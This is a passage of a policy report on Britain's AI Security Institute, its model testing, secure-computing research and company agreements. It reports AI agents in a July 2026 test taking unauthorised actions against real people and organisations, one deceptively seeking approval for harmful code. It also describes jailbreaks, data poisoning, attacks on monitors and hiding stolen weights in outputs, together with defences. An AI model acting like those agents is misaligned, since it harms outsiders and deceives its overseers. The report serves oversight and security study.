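The most general document has the most signatories, with 18 countries. A government can sign advice on building secure software without offending anyone or committing to anything. The signatures therefore show that the countries' experts agree about good engineering, but they are little evidence of whether those countries would act together against a particular state.

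A missing signature is harder to interpret. Canada's agency signed the guidance of April 2024 and both 2026 documents, so its absence in May 2025 was probably due to timing or staffing rather than a dispute. The allies may not have signed the September 2026 advisory because it concerns American companies, and much of the evidence probably came from those companies' records, which an allied agency might not have been able to check. It is also possible that Washington did not ask anyone else to sign.

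The United States had wanted foreign support. In April 2026 the State Department told its diplomats to raise Chinese distillation with foreign governments, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). When the advisory appeared nearly five months later, no foreign agency had signed it. MI5 issued its alert about the Chinese research funder three weeks after that, so Britain was willing to criticise China publicly in some cases. That alert relied on MI5's own intelligence and was meant for academics in Britain.

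## How the UK AI Security Institute took on national security work

The AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's science and technology department, works directly with frontier developers and often sees their models before the public does. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. That same month, AI companies at a summit at Bletchley Park agreed that governments should test their models before release.

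### The change of February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The government's announcement, reposted by the defence trade body ADS as *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), narrowed the institute's focus to risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

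The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would do research jointly with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the defence ministry's research organisation, to assess the risks of frontier AI. It would also draw on the expertise of the NCSC.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", although the announcement contained many changes. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, said it had focused on security from the start.

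Older documents largely support Hogarth. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, included both safety and security in the institute's remit. In February 2024, the institute planned to test whether models would help people carry out chemical, biological or cyber attacks, and how they affect individuals and society. That October, it argued that state testers could bring national security expertise to their assessments.

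### Whether the work changed

Staff numbers and budgets are weak evidence on this question, because an institute can grow without changing what it studies. AISI (2024) reported that the department had one AI researcher when Hogarth arrived in June 2023, and that the institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, before it changed its name.

The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists 25 posts from before the change, and none of their titles or summaries mentions bias or freedom of speech. The subjects the government dropped were therefore mostly ones on which the institute had published little.

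AISI continued to research how AI affects people under its new name. It studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how models persuade people, and whether models identify themselves as AI when asked. It also measured how much models speed up office tasks, which has little to do with security. It kept working on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and in February 2026 it announced 60 research grants from a fund that had reached £27 million.

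AISI's work on crime does look new. From 2025 it published posts on future crimes that AI might make possible, on AI-generated images of child abuse and on fraud.

A larger shift came in 2026, when the word "cyber" appeared in ten titles, after appearing in none from 2024 or 2025. AISI found that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete alone was doubling every few months, so it would probably have written more about hacking even if its name had not changed.

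On this evidence, the institute's work changed little with its new name, except that it added work on crime. Its closer work with the defence laboratory and the security agencies is harder to judge, since they would keep much of it secret. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, mentions exercises and briefings for national security partners in *Our 2025 year in review* but gives no details.

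### The case against the change

One early critic was Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation that often criticises the AI industry. Khlaaf took the partnership with the defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning its attention to frontier AI in defence and national security. Khlaaf thought such use was dangerous in itself, because the models have security weaknesses and an adversary might extract the sensitive data used to train them. Khlaaf would welcome AISI finding these problems, but worried that it might also examine the models superficially "under the banner of security" and approve them before they were ready. Khlaaf wanted independent evaluation, kept separate from partnerships with industry.

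The government gave critics some reason to worry about AISI's independence. In the same announcement, Kyle revealed an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. A different government unit had negotiated the agreement, but ministers now had an interest in the success of a company whose models AISI tests.

The government justified the change by arguing that a clearer focus on the most serious risks would protect citizens, and that public confidence in AI would then help the economy grow. That doesn't resolve Khlaaf's objection, because a government that wants people to adopt AI also has a reason to hope its testers find nothing alarming.

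AISI has nevertheless published results that developers probably didn't welcome. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. This is only partly reassuring, because outsiders can't tell whether AISI has withheld other findings.

### How testing helps a developer

A developer gives AISI access to a model, sometimes with safeguards switched off so that testers can measure what the model can do. In other tests, the safeguards stay on and specialists try to defeat them. The specialists can report any weakness they find to the developer, then try again after the developer changes the safeguards.

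The report needs to be private at first, because if AISI published a working method immediately, anyone could use it before the company had a fix. For the same reason, researchers who find flaws in ordinary software often give the maker time to repair them before publishing. In September 2025, AISI and the NCSC published a study of how far that approach suits AI safeguards.

The best documented example is AISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards against the misuse of biology. Beaumont reports that the work uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to a universal jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards that works for many different forbidden requests. He says that AISI's work with developers led to concrete fixes, but not how many weaknesses the companies fixed or how long that took.

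By the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models. The tests give a developer access to skilled attackers it could not easily hire, who can draw on government knowledge of weapons and hostile states. The British state learns what new models can do, in some cases before their release.

Most of this testing protects the public from misuse by a developer's customers. It protects the developer only indirectly, by making a scandal or the hurried withdrawal of a model less likely. It offers little protection if the weights are stolen, because someone who copied them could train the safeguards out of the model.

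Some of AISI's research bears on sabotage. With Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, it studied attackers who plant corrupted examples in a model's training data, and found that this may be easier than researchers had believed. AISI's attacks on companies' internal monitors also test whether a developer would notice an AI agent misbehaving inside its systems. But none of the posts AISI lists is mainly about stopping the theft of a developer's model weights. The government has left that work largely to a joint research programme on secure computing.

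AISI also cannot make a company fix the problems it finds. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) calls AISI's work invaluable but warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ". *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot demand a model to test either. In September 2026, the White House asked American developers to temporarily withhold new models from AISI.

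### The incident of July 2026

To measure a model's full capabilities, AISI sometimes needs a more dangerous version than ordinary customers get. In late July 2026, agents running on two such versions went beyond their test and acted against real people and organisations.

AISI gave its account in its *Incident Report* of 4 August 2026. Staff had set agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks and run it 122 times with seven models. They gave the agents internet access to download tools, as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

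In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and deceptively sought approval. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, because people were alert.

The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. General security monitoring had detected the data, because AISI had no system for watching this kind of test as it ran. Later that day AISI cut off all users' access to the models under test and briefed the NCSC, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. OpenAI (2026) says it heard from AISI on 3 August, six days after the discovery.

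AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. It had not told the agents what they must not do online. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not finish the task by permitted means. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI could not establish when the agents understood they were dealing with real people, or how far they believed everything was part of the test.

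AISI's record is mixed for a developer deciding whether to trust a state body with its models. Neither AISI nor OpenAI reported any loss of weights or company secrets, and no agent tried to break into AISI's other systems. Staff acted fast once the alarm went off, but that was three days after the first unauthorised action. A spy who got into the same machines might also have had days to use powerful models without their hacking filters.

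AISI had looked for weaknesses in its own systems before the July incident. In April 2026 it reported that an agent confined to its research platform could work out which organisation was running it and infer the identity of a human operator. Three weeks before the incident, it described using frontier models to search the same platform for faulty settings. The July failure came from a deliberate choice about internet access, which such a search might not have caught.

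A private tester would not necessarily have been safer. OpenAI disclosed on the same day that the security company Irregular had accidentally connected one of its tests to the internet, and that a model had then broken into a real website.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest cyber tests. Several of its teams then worked on security with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, which a private tester could not count on. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them. This was the first phase, and AISI said that work remained. It also planned an independent review by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models.

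The longer-term risk for AISI is that developers will trust it with less. OpenAI thanked AISI for its cooperation but said it would review how it handles outside testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. Stricter terms could protect outsiders and OpenAI, but might also stop AISI from finding out what a model can do.

### The best practice paper and the letter

Developers run their own agents with broad access and reduced safeguards, so they face similar dangers. On 12 October, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) addressed risks that arise during development, before a model reaches customers. AISI argued that AI had advanced faster than several of the practices developers use to manage risk and oversee their systems. It set out the technical practices it considered most urgent and offered to develop them with the companies.

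AISI hopes this work will inform formal standards. The British code on AI cyber security became a European standard in much the same way. But AISI wrote that it "is not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It has no power to do so, and threatening companies would be risky because they can stop sending it models.

The Commons committee wanted Parliament to go further. In November it identified ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including no legal duty to report incidents and no power to halt a model's release. It also wanted stronger controls on how developers train models and use them internally, where AISI had asked only for voluntary improvement.

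AISI's directors then took their concerns to the Prime Minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which they wrote on 29 November and the government published the next day. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that day that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

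The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported AISI's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work for more powerful systems. Almost two years after dropping "Safety" from its name, the institute was still warning about safety in the original sense. Its warning covered methods used by its industry partners, which remain free to stop working with it.

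## The British research programme on securing AI computing

AISI, its parent department and the NCSC run a research programme on preventing the theft of AI models, separate from AISI's tests of what models can do. The UK government set out the plans on 29 January 2026 in a call for information, which invited views from companies and researchers. The programme's aim is to find better ways to protect model weights and other sensitive material in the computing environments where developers train and run advanced models. The government hopes this will also make frontier developers trust Britain enough to build there.

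Besides theft and sabotage, the government worries that attackers may access the sensitive data AI systems process, and that AI agents may undermine the security of the computers they run on.

### The eight research areas

| Research area | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Cross-domain gateways | Control what passes between networks of different trust |
| Trusted computing | Prove that machines run approved hardware, software and weights |
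| Digital rights management | Make weights harder to copy, and confirm that a system runs the right ones |
| Confidential computing | Keep data and weights encrypted in memory while chips work on them |
| Advanced cryptography | Let computers work on sensitive data while exposing less of it |
| Monitoring of internal links | Spot an intruder moving between chips, servers and storage |
| Observability | Collect records from the whole system, so that staff can detect and investigate a break-in |
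| Defence against adversarial queries | Limit what outsiders can learn about a model from its answers |

The list was provisional. Respondents had until 28 February to send up to five unclassified pages, and the trade association techUK gathered its members' views at an online meeting (*Member roundtable*, 2026). The government offered no money at that stage, but planned to use the replies to refine its priorities and design technical pilots. It said it might publish a summary.

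By early December 2026 the programme did not appear to have published a summary or announced any award or pilot, though pilots may be running in private. The October funding package in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £120 million more for AISI, which could spend some of it on this work, but none of the package's four AI security items is specifically for securing AI computing. The Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a separate programme, has invited proposals on overlapping subjects. It wants ways to process agents' sensitive data in isolation and, in *AI Supply Chain Security*, tools against hidden backdoors in ready-made models.

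### Gateways between networks

A developer's model weights sit on servers that must answer queries from outside users. Disconnecting those servers from outside networks would protect the weights, but the developer could no longer serve its customers. A cross-domain gateway is a compromise. Australian government guidance, *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025), defines it as a way to securely connect separate networks that may have different security policies and levels of trust.

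When a customer's question arrives from the internet, the gateway could check that it is plain text below a certain length, copy the words into a new message and discard the original, along with any malicious code inside it. It could let text answers out and block every other kind of file. An intruder who has taken over an employee's laptop would then have no ordinary connection to the servers that hold the weights.

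Defence and intelligence organisations have long used such gateways. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026), published in May, is meant for any organisation that expects targeted attacks from people who can exploit unknown software flaws and combine several attacks. Frontier developers fit that description. The NCSC warns against treating a gateway as a single box that removes the risk. It prefers a series of checks, each adding some confidence in the data, as Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* explains. In October the agency discussed wider industrial use with companies at a session advertised in techUK's *Cross domain* (2026).

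A gateway does not stop someone who already has legitimate access to the protected side. It may also let through a stolen secret that looks like an ordinary answer. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much a gateway would slow a large AI cluster, and the government made performance part of the research problem.

### Limits on outbound traffic

A developer can also limit how much data leaves a data centre. The limit works whatever the data looks like, and the developer doesn't need to know how a thief got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network.

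Take a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The file is one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the time needed to send it is the number of bits divided by the speed of the line:

- At 1 gigabit per second, 8 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
- At 1 megabit per second, 8 trillion ÷ 1 million = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

Security staff might not notice a theft that takes 2.2 hours, but they have a reasonable chance of noticing one that takes 93 days. Delay also reduces the value of what the thief gets. A three-month theft would use up a large part of the roughly half-year lead that closed models had over open ones on AISI's cyber tasks.

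The lower limit, one megabit per second, would be hard on customers because it allows only about 11 gigabytes a day. Companies that run models for the public often send out hundreds of gigabytes a day, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. The limit might suit an unreleased model used by a few hundred researchers.

A thief may accept a slightly worse model in order to compress the weights and steal them faster. If the file shrinks to a quarter of its size, a theft that would have taken 93 days takes 23. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats this as a practical danger, though it still rates strict upload limits among the simplest and most effective defences. Developers can also compress their models' answers. Ordinary text generally shrinks more than weights do, so this allows a lower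 upload limit without sending customers less. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* also suggests a layered system in which the most capable model answers only short questions from a weaker one, and the weaker model writes the full text for the customer.

The limit must also cover the whole site. If each server is allowed 1 megabit per second, a thief who controls 10,000 servers can take a ten-thousandth of the file from each and finish in about 13 minutes. Even with a single limit for the site, the thief could stay under it for months by hiding pieces of the weights in normal answers, for instance by encoding them in the choice between two equally natural words.

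Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, designed a check for pieces of a stolen model hidden in a language model's responses. A language model picks each word partly at random, using numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the seed, a separate trusted server can repeat the calculation and should get almost the same answer. Hiding a message changes the words, which creates a mismatch. Small rounding differences between runs still let a thief hide a little information. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information a thief could hide to less than 0.5 per cent of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model on a site that sends out a terabyte a day, they calculate that the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

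The check should take fairly little compute, since the trusted server tests only a random sample and can process a finished answer several times faster than a model can write one. But the largest model tested was far smaller than a frontier model. The method also does not protect against distillation, because a distiller collects genuine answers.

Insiders are a bigger gap, because an employee may be able to raise the limit, use a maintenance connection whose traffic nobody counts, or walk out with a storage drive. Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft and developers' laptops from their analysis.

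### Proving what a machine runs

Encryption can make a stolen drive useless, unless the thief also gets the key. But the developer's own servers need the key to run the model, and an attacker may have tampered with them. Attestation checks a server before it is trusted. As the machine starts, its hardware takes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software it loads and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint, so another computer can check the software by comparing its fingerprint with a list of approved ones.

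The Confidential Computing Consortium (2026), an industry group that promotes the technology, described in its reply to the government how a developer could use attestation to control copying. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a separate secure device, which releases it only to a machine that passes the attestation check. Someone who copies the encrypted file to servers in another country cannot use the weights without the key.

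This protects against altered software and against copies of the encrypted file. It shows only that nobody has changed the approved software, not that the software is safe, and a fingerprint taken at start-up won't reveal a break-in an hour later. The key also becomes a target, and it may be only a few dozen bytes long, so no limit on outbound traffic would stop a thief from sending it out. An insider who can add a program to the approved list may not need to steal the key.

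The attestation check happens when a machine starts, so it shouldn't slow down each answer. AMD, Intel, Arm and Nvidia produce incompatible kinds of attestation report, so the consortium wants research on making them work together. The government wants the reports to cover model weights and AI agents as well as hardware and ordinary software.

Attestation might eventually also help regulators check what developers say about their systems. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), ministers promised to give details in the coming months of support for this wider field, called AI verification.

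### Confidential computing

Encryption protects a model's weights on a disk or a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt them before using them. They are then readable in the machine's memory, where the data centre's operator, or anyone who has taken over its management software, could copy them. This matters most to developers that rent their computers.

Confidential computing closes that gap with hardware that isolates the program and encrypts its memory with keys the machine's operator never has. Intel builds this protection into its processors, and Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, extends it to those chips and the links between them.

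In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs on the same server with confidential computing on and off to measure how much it reduces performance.

| Job | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering on one chip, well configured | Under 1% |
| Answering on four chips, well configured | About 1.5% |
| Answering on eight chips, well configured | About 3% |
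| Answering on one chip, unmodified software | 34 to 39% |
| Training on eight chips | 10 to 13% |

Protected chips calculate almost as fast as unprotected ones. Much of the delay arises because the main processor sends them instructions through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction. In one test, the software sent about 185 instructions for each step of its answer, adding roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that had taken 4.5 milliseconds. Bundling the instructions together removes most of this delay. In a simplified test, it cut the protected system's time from 2.4 times the unprotected system's to 1.04 times.

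Other work points to the same bottleneck. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that calculation slowed very little on another Nvidia chip of the same generation, and traced the delays to the connection between the chip and the processor, which handles transfers one at a time. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports that earlier research on the previous generation of chips identified that connection as an important source of delay.

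Training slows down more because the chips constantly exchange results over encrypted links. A 90-day run would take roughly 9 to 13 days longer, a noticeable delay for a developer racing its rivals. That figure may be wrong for a frontier model, because Asad and Grunseid tested one server with eight chips, and frontier training uses thousands of chips in many servers. They also work for Confidential.ai, a company that presumably benefits if the measured slowdown is small.

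More importantly, they measured the overhead of the protection but did not test whether it works. An attacker may still learn secrets from side channels, such as how long a calculation takes or how much power it uses, and the government lists better resistance to such attacks as a research goal. The Confidential Computing Consortium acknowledges that the technology does not fully prevent attackers from copying a model through its public interface or planting false information in an agent's memory.

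### Watching the links between chips

A frontier model is usually too large for one chip, so the developer spreads it over many. An intruder who controls a single server may hold only part of the weights and have to reach other servers in the cluster to collect the rest. Monitoring the links between servers could detect this, for example when a server requests files that its current job doesn't need.

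The volume of data moving inside the cluster is a poor warning sign of theft, because large transfers are normal there. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, four chips exchanged data over encrypted links at 156 gigabytes per second, fast enough to move a terabyte in under seven seconds. The monitoring software would have to recognise unusual patterns instead, and it might miss an intruder who copied the weights slowly during jobs that already use them.

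Monitoring also conflicts with confidential computing. Encrypted links hide their contents from monitors as well as spies. Nvidia switches off detailed timing and performance records in its confidential computing mode because they could leak secrets, but security staff might want those records after a break-in. The government's programme includes both stronger encryption and better monitoring, so somebody will have to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

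Encrypting the links costs about 10 to 18 per cent of their capacity. The extra cost of monitoring them is unknown.

### Why the state pays, and who would buy

Frontier developers already have a strong motive to protect models that are expensive to build. One argument for public money is that a theft may harm the country more than the company, which also justifies the free advice to start-ups. Another is that developers can't solve most of these problems alone. Chip companies design the encrypted links and the attestation, and a developer that paid for a better design would also be paying for its rivals' security, so each developer has a reason to wait for another to pay. The state also has knowledge that companies lack about the most capable attackers and the gateways its own agencies use against them.

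The government also has a commercial motive. It believes Britain is strong in trusted computing and cross-domain technology, and AI developers would be new customers for the firms that make these technologies.

Public research makes more sense for security products that don't yet exist than for measures a developer could install today, such as a limit on outbound traffic. An obvious objection to public funding is that companies as rich as Alphabet should pay for their own security. Parliament could require frontier developers to meet a high security standard and leave them to find the technology. That would create a market quickly, but developers couldn't buy the products they needed to comply until someone had developed them.

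Demand is uncertain enough that the government asked respondents who the likely customers would be. The consortium named organisations with valuable models or very sensitive data, including public bodies, defence and health care, and expected regulation to drive many of the purchases. If that is right, much of the money for confidential computing will come from customers who want to protect their own records, and the same hardware will also protect developers' model weights. Products designed only to stop the theft of huge files have a much smaller market, because few companies have a terabyte-sized file to keep secret and those that do may prefer to build their own defences.

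The state could become the first buyer. In August 2026 the UK government opened a competition that offers British AI companies development contracts, and one of its challenges, set with the NCSC, concerns the security of AI agents. Sovereign AI, the government programme running the competition, expects most contracts to be worth £1 million to £3 million, and successful firms can use the work to win other customers. Ministers announced the first two winners in the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026). Arondite will help the armed forces switch between suppliers' models, and Doubleword will try to make models cheaper to run. Neither project is about protecting weights, and Doubleword will provide open models.

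## Britain's memoranda of understanding with AI companies

The British government has written agreements with several AI companies, usually in the form of a memorandum of understanding. Ministers have signed broad memoranda that cover public services, science and investment as well as security. AISI has separate research agreements on testing and safety.

| Date | Company | Type | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
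| February 2025 | Anthropic | Government-wide | Peter Kyle, then technology secretary; Dario Amodei, chief executive |
| June 2025 | Cohere | Government-wide | Not named in the published text |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Government-wide | Kyle; Sam Altman, chief executive |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Government-wide | Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor; Demis Hassabis, chief executive |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Research | AISI and the company |
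| February 2026 | ElevenLabs | Research | AISI and the company |
| May 2026 | Microsoft | Research | AISI and the company |
| June 2026 | ElevenLabs | Government-wide | Kanishka Narayan, AI minister; Mateusz Staniszewski, chief executive |

Cohere is a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses. ElevenLabs, founded in Britain, makes artificial voices. Anthropic and OpenAI were already working with AISI when they signed their memoranda.

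### What the two sides agreed

The earliest text, the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), is mainly about helping people find government information and services online. On security, Anthropic and the science and technology department agreed to continue research with AISI into the capabilities and risks of AI systems. They also hoped to work on "securing the supply chain for advanced AI", but did not explain what that would involve. Anthropic would let the government use its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models.

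The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) uses the word "may" for most of its specific ideas. OpenAI may take part in AI Growth Zones, the areas where the government wants data centres, and may set up a programme to share technical information with AISI. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) includes a section on defence, where Cohere might provide training and help to inform policy. This would give a possible supplier some influence over the government that would be buying from it.

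Google DeepMind offered the most access of the companies that signed memoranda. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) provides for AISI to get "priority technical access" to the company's frontier models. It also provides for exchanging information on signs that AI progress is speeding up, economic effects and new security risks. British scientists get priority access to the company's research tools, and the company will explore a version of its Gemini model for government departments. But the two sides did not define "priority" or agree that AISI would see models before release.

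AISI's own agreements are narrower. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared data, joint publications and teams that work together. The teams' first subjects are AI's economic effects and ways of monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs that it is pursuing the wrong goal. AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* covers methods for testing dangerous abilities and safeguards, and research on how chatbots affect people in sensitive situations. AISI and ElevenLabs study whether people can tell when a voice is artificial, and the two sides agreed to continue this work in the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026).

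Microsoft signed with AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at the same time. Microsoft argues in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* that it can't test for national security risks alone, because only such institutes and the agencies they work with have the necessary expertise. Signing with both also means Microsoft doesn't depend on just one government's testers.

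None of the five government-wide memoranda mentions spying or the theft of models. Their security provisions mostly concern the public and national computer networks. This is a large omission, given that Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian in October 2026 that the companies' defences were too weak to stop a hostile state from taking their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). Officials may discuss theft with these companies privately, and the government's research on secure computing addresses it separately.

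### The clause on legal effect

All five government-wide memoranda state, in nearly the same sentence, that the agreement is voluntary and not legally binding, and that it does not affect binding agreements or future government purchasing decisions. Neither side could therefore sue the other for doing nothing.

The Google DeepMind memorandum is more detailed. It lasts 36 months, until about December 2028, while the others have no end date. Taking part will neither help nor harm the company when it competes for public contracts, and neither side has to spend any money. The formal party on the company's side is Google LLC of Mountain View, California, although Google DeepMind is based in London and Hassabis signed for it.

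The memoranda also contain no targets, and neither side has to publish results. For example, an outsider could not tell from OpenAI's memorandum whether the company's information-sharing programme exists.

### What each side gains

The government wants to see new models early so that AISI can find dangers before the public can use them. It also wants help with its own defences. According to the UK government, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, asked leading AI companies in April 2026 to help build systems that autonomously find and fix weaknesses in critical networks. Google DeepMind had already agreed to explore something similar.

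Investment is harder to trace to the memoranda. When Kendall signed the memorandum with Google DeepMind, the UK government (2025) noted that it included no financial commitments. The government said a wider technology deal with the United States had helped secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in a single month.

OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million to AISI's fund for alignment research, according to Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), and Microsoft also contributed. OpenAI's share is about a fifth of the £27 million total. The fund pays outside researchers, not AISI's testers, but OpenAI's contribution gives the institute a reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models it tests.

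A developer gets access to AISI's specialists and a good relationship with ministers. It may also improve its chances of winning public contracts. The science and technology department chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website. The assistant will begin by helping people find work and training. Anthropic says the project builds on its memorandum.

That doesn't show officials broke the clause on purchasing. But Anthropic had been discussing with the department how to bring AI into public services since it signed the memorandum. A competitor without one would have known less about what the department wanted, even if officials ran the selection fairly.

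### The case against the memoranda

The most common complaint about the memoranda is that they are vague. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* called the OpenAI agreement nebulous and noted that it did not bind either side. This helps Britain, which remains free to accept a better offer from Anthropic. Engadget worried more about influence, since officials who come to depend on a company's tools may be more willing to favour it in policy decisions.

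Critics had already made a similar argument about an agreement with Google in July 2025. DESIblitz reported that they called it "dangerously naive" because it could make the public sector too reliant on private technology firms and make those firms harder to regulate.

Ministers can sign a memorandum without a vote in Parliament because it is neither a law nor a treaty. MPs can question ministers about it afterwards but cannot amend or reject it.

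The government answers the charge of favouritism with the clause on purchasing. More broadly, it argues that it can't understand the risks without the companies' help. When AISI announced its work with Microsoft, it called sustained cooperation in both directions "essential". That is a good reason to work with developers, but a weaker reason to do so on terms that nobody can check. A yearly public list of completed projects would not require a company to reveal any secrets.

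### The American request of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. It had been tightening its control over frontier models since early summer, and in June it temporarily barred foreigners from two Anthropic models. The Department of Commerce had raised concerns that users could get round the models' safeguards, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

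The White House also asked OpenAI that month to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Officials then took over decisions about which organisations could use the most capable models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called the arrangement voluntary, but people who spoke to CNBC disagreed.

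Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for computer security and the life sciences, on 1 September. American organisations had tested it, but AISI had not. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic wrote that only American organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the American government to widen access.

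Politico revealed the White House's request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security. A senior American official said the reason was "because they're American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model. The White House wanted to be sure American systems were secure before it let partners have the models. Presumably it wanted to give American organisations time to fix weaknesses that a new model could find.

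On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after private lobbying by Narayan. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was longer for Mythos 5.1, because AISI had already been without that model for more than three weeks when Politico published its story.

### What each company did

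Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Some later reports, including *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describe this as a response to the White House's request. The dates fit only if officials made the request, or something like it, weeks before Politico learned of it. That is plausible, since Anthropic was already discussing access with the government on 1 September. The company declined to comment.

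OpenAI's conduct is less clear. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in the week of its release, just after Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1. If American policy covered every new frontier model, either OpenAI had permission or officials applied the policy unevenly. On 22 September, OpenAI released two smaller models in the same family, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get early access to the new models, but neither company confirmed this.

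Reports of the original request named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Telegraph's account of the reversal also named Google, so the White House may have approached Google too. No report established that Google had withheld a model from AISI.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) kept working during the hold. On 28 September it published its finding that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Once a model is on general sale, AISI can also use it like any other customer, but that access comes too late to find problems before release and may not include the special versions with weaker safeguards. Mythos 5.1 was a harder case because no British organisation could use it.

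### How Britain responded

British ministers avoided a public quarrel, and Narayan lobbied in private. When Anthropic left AISI out, the Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Mythos 5.1.

The government became more assertive after securing AISI's continued early access, which Narayan confirmed on 12 October (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). In a speech planned for the same day, he was to warn that frontier laboratories must strengthen their security and could not be left to regulate themselves.

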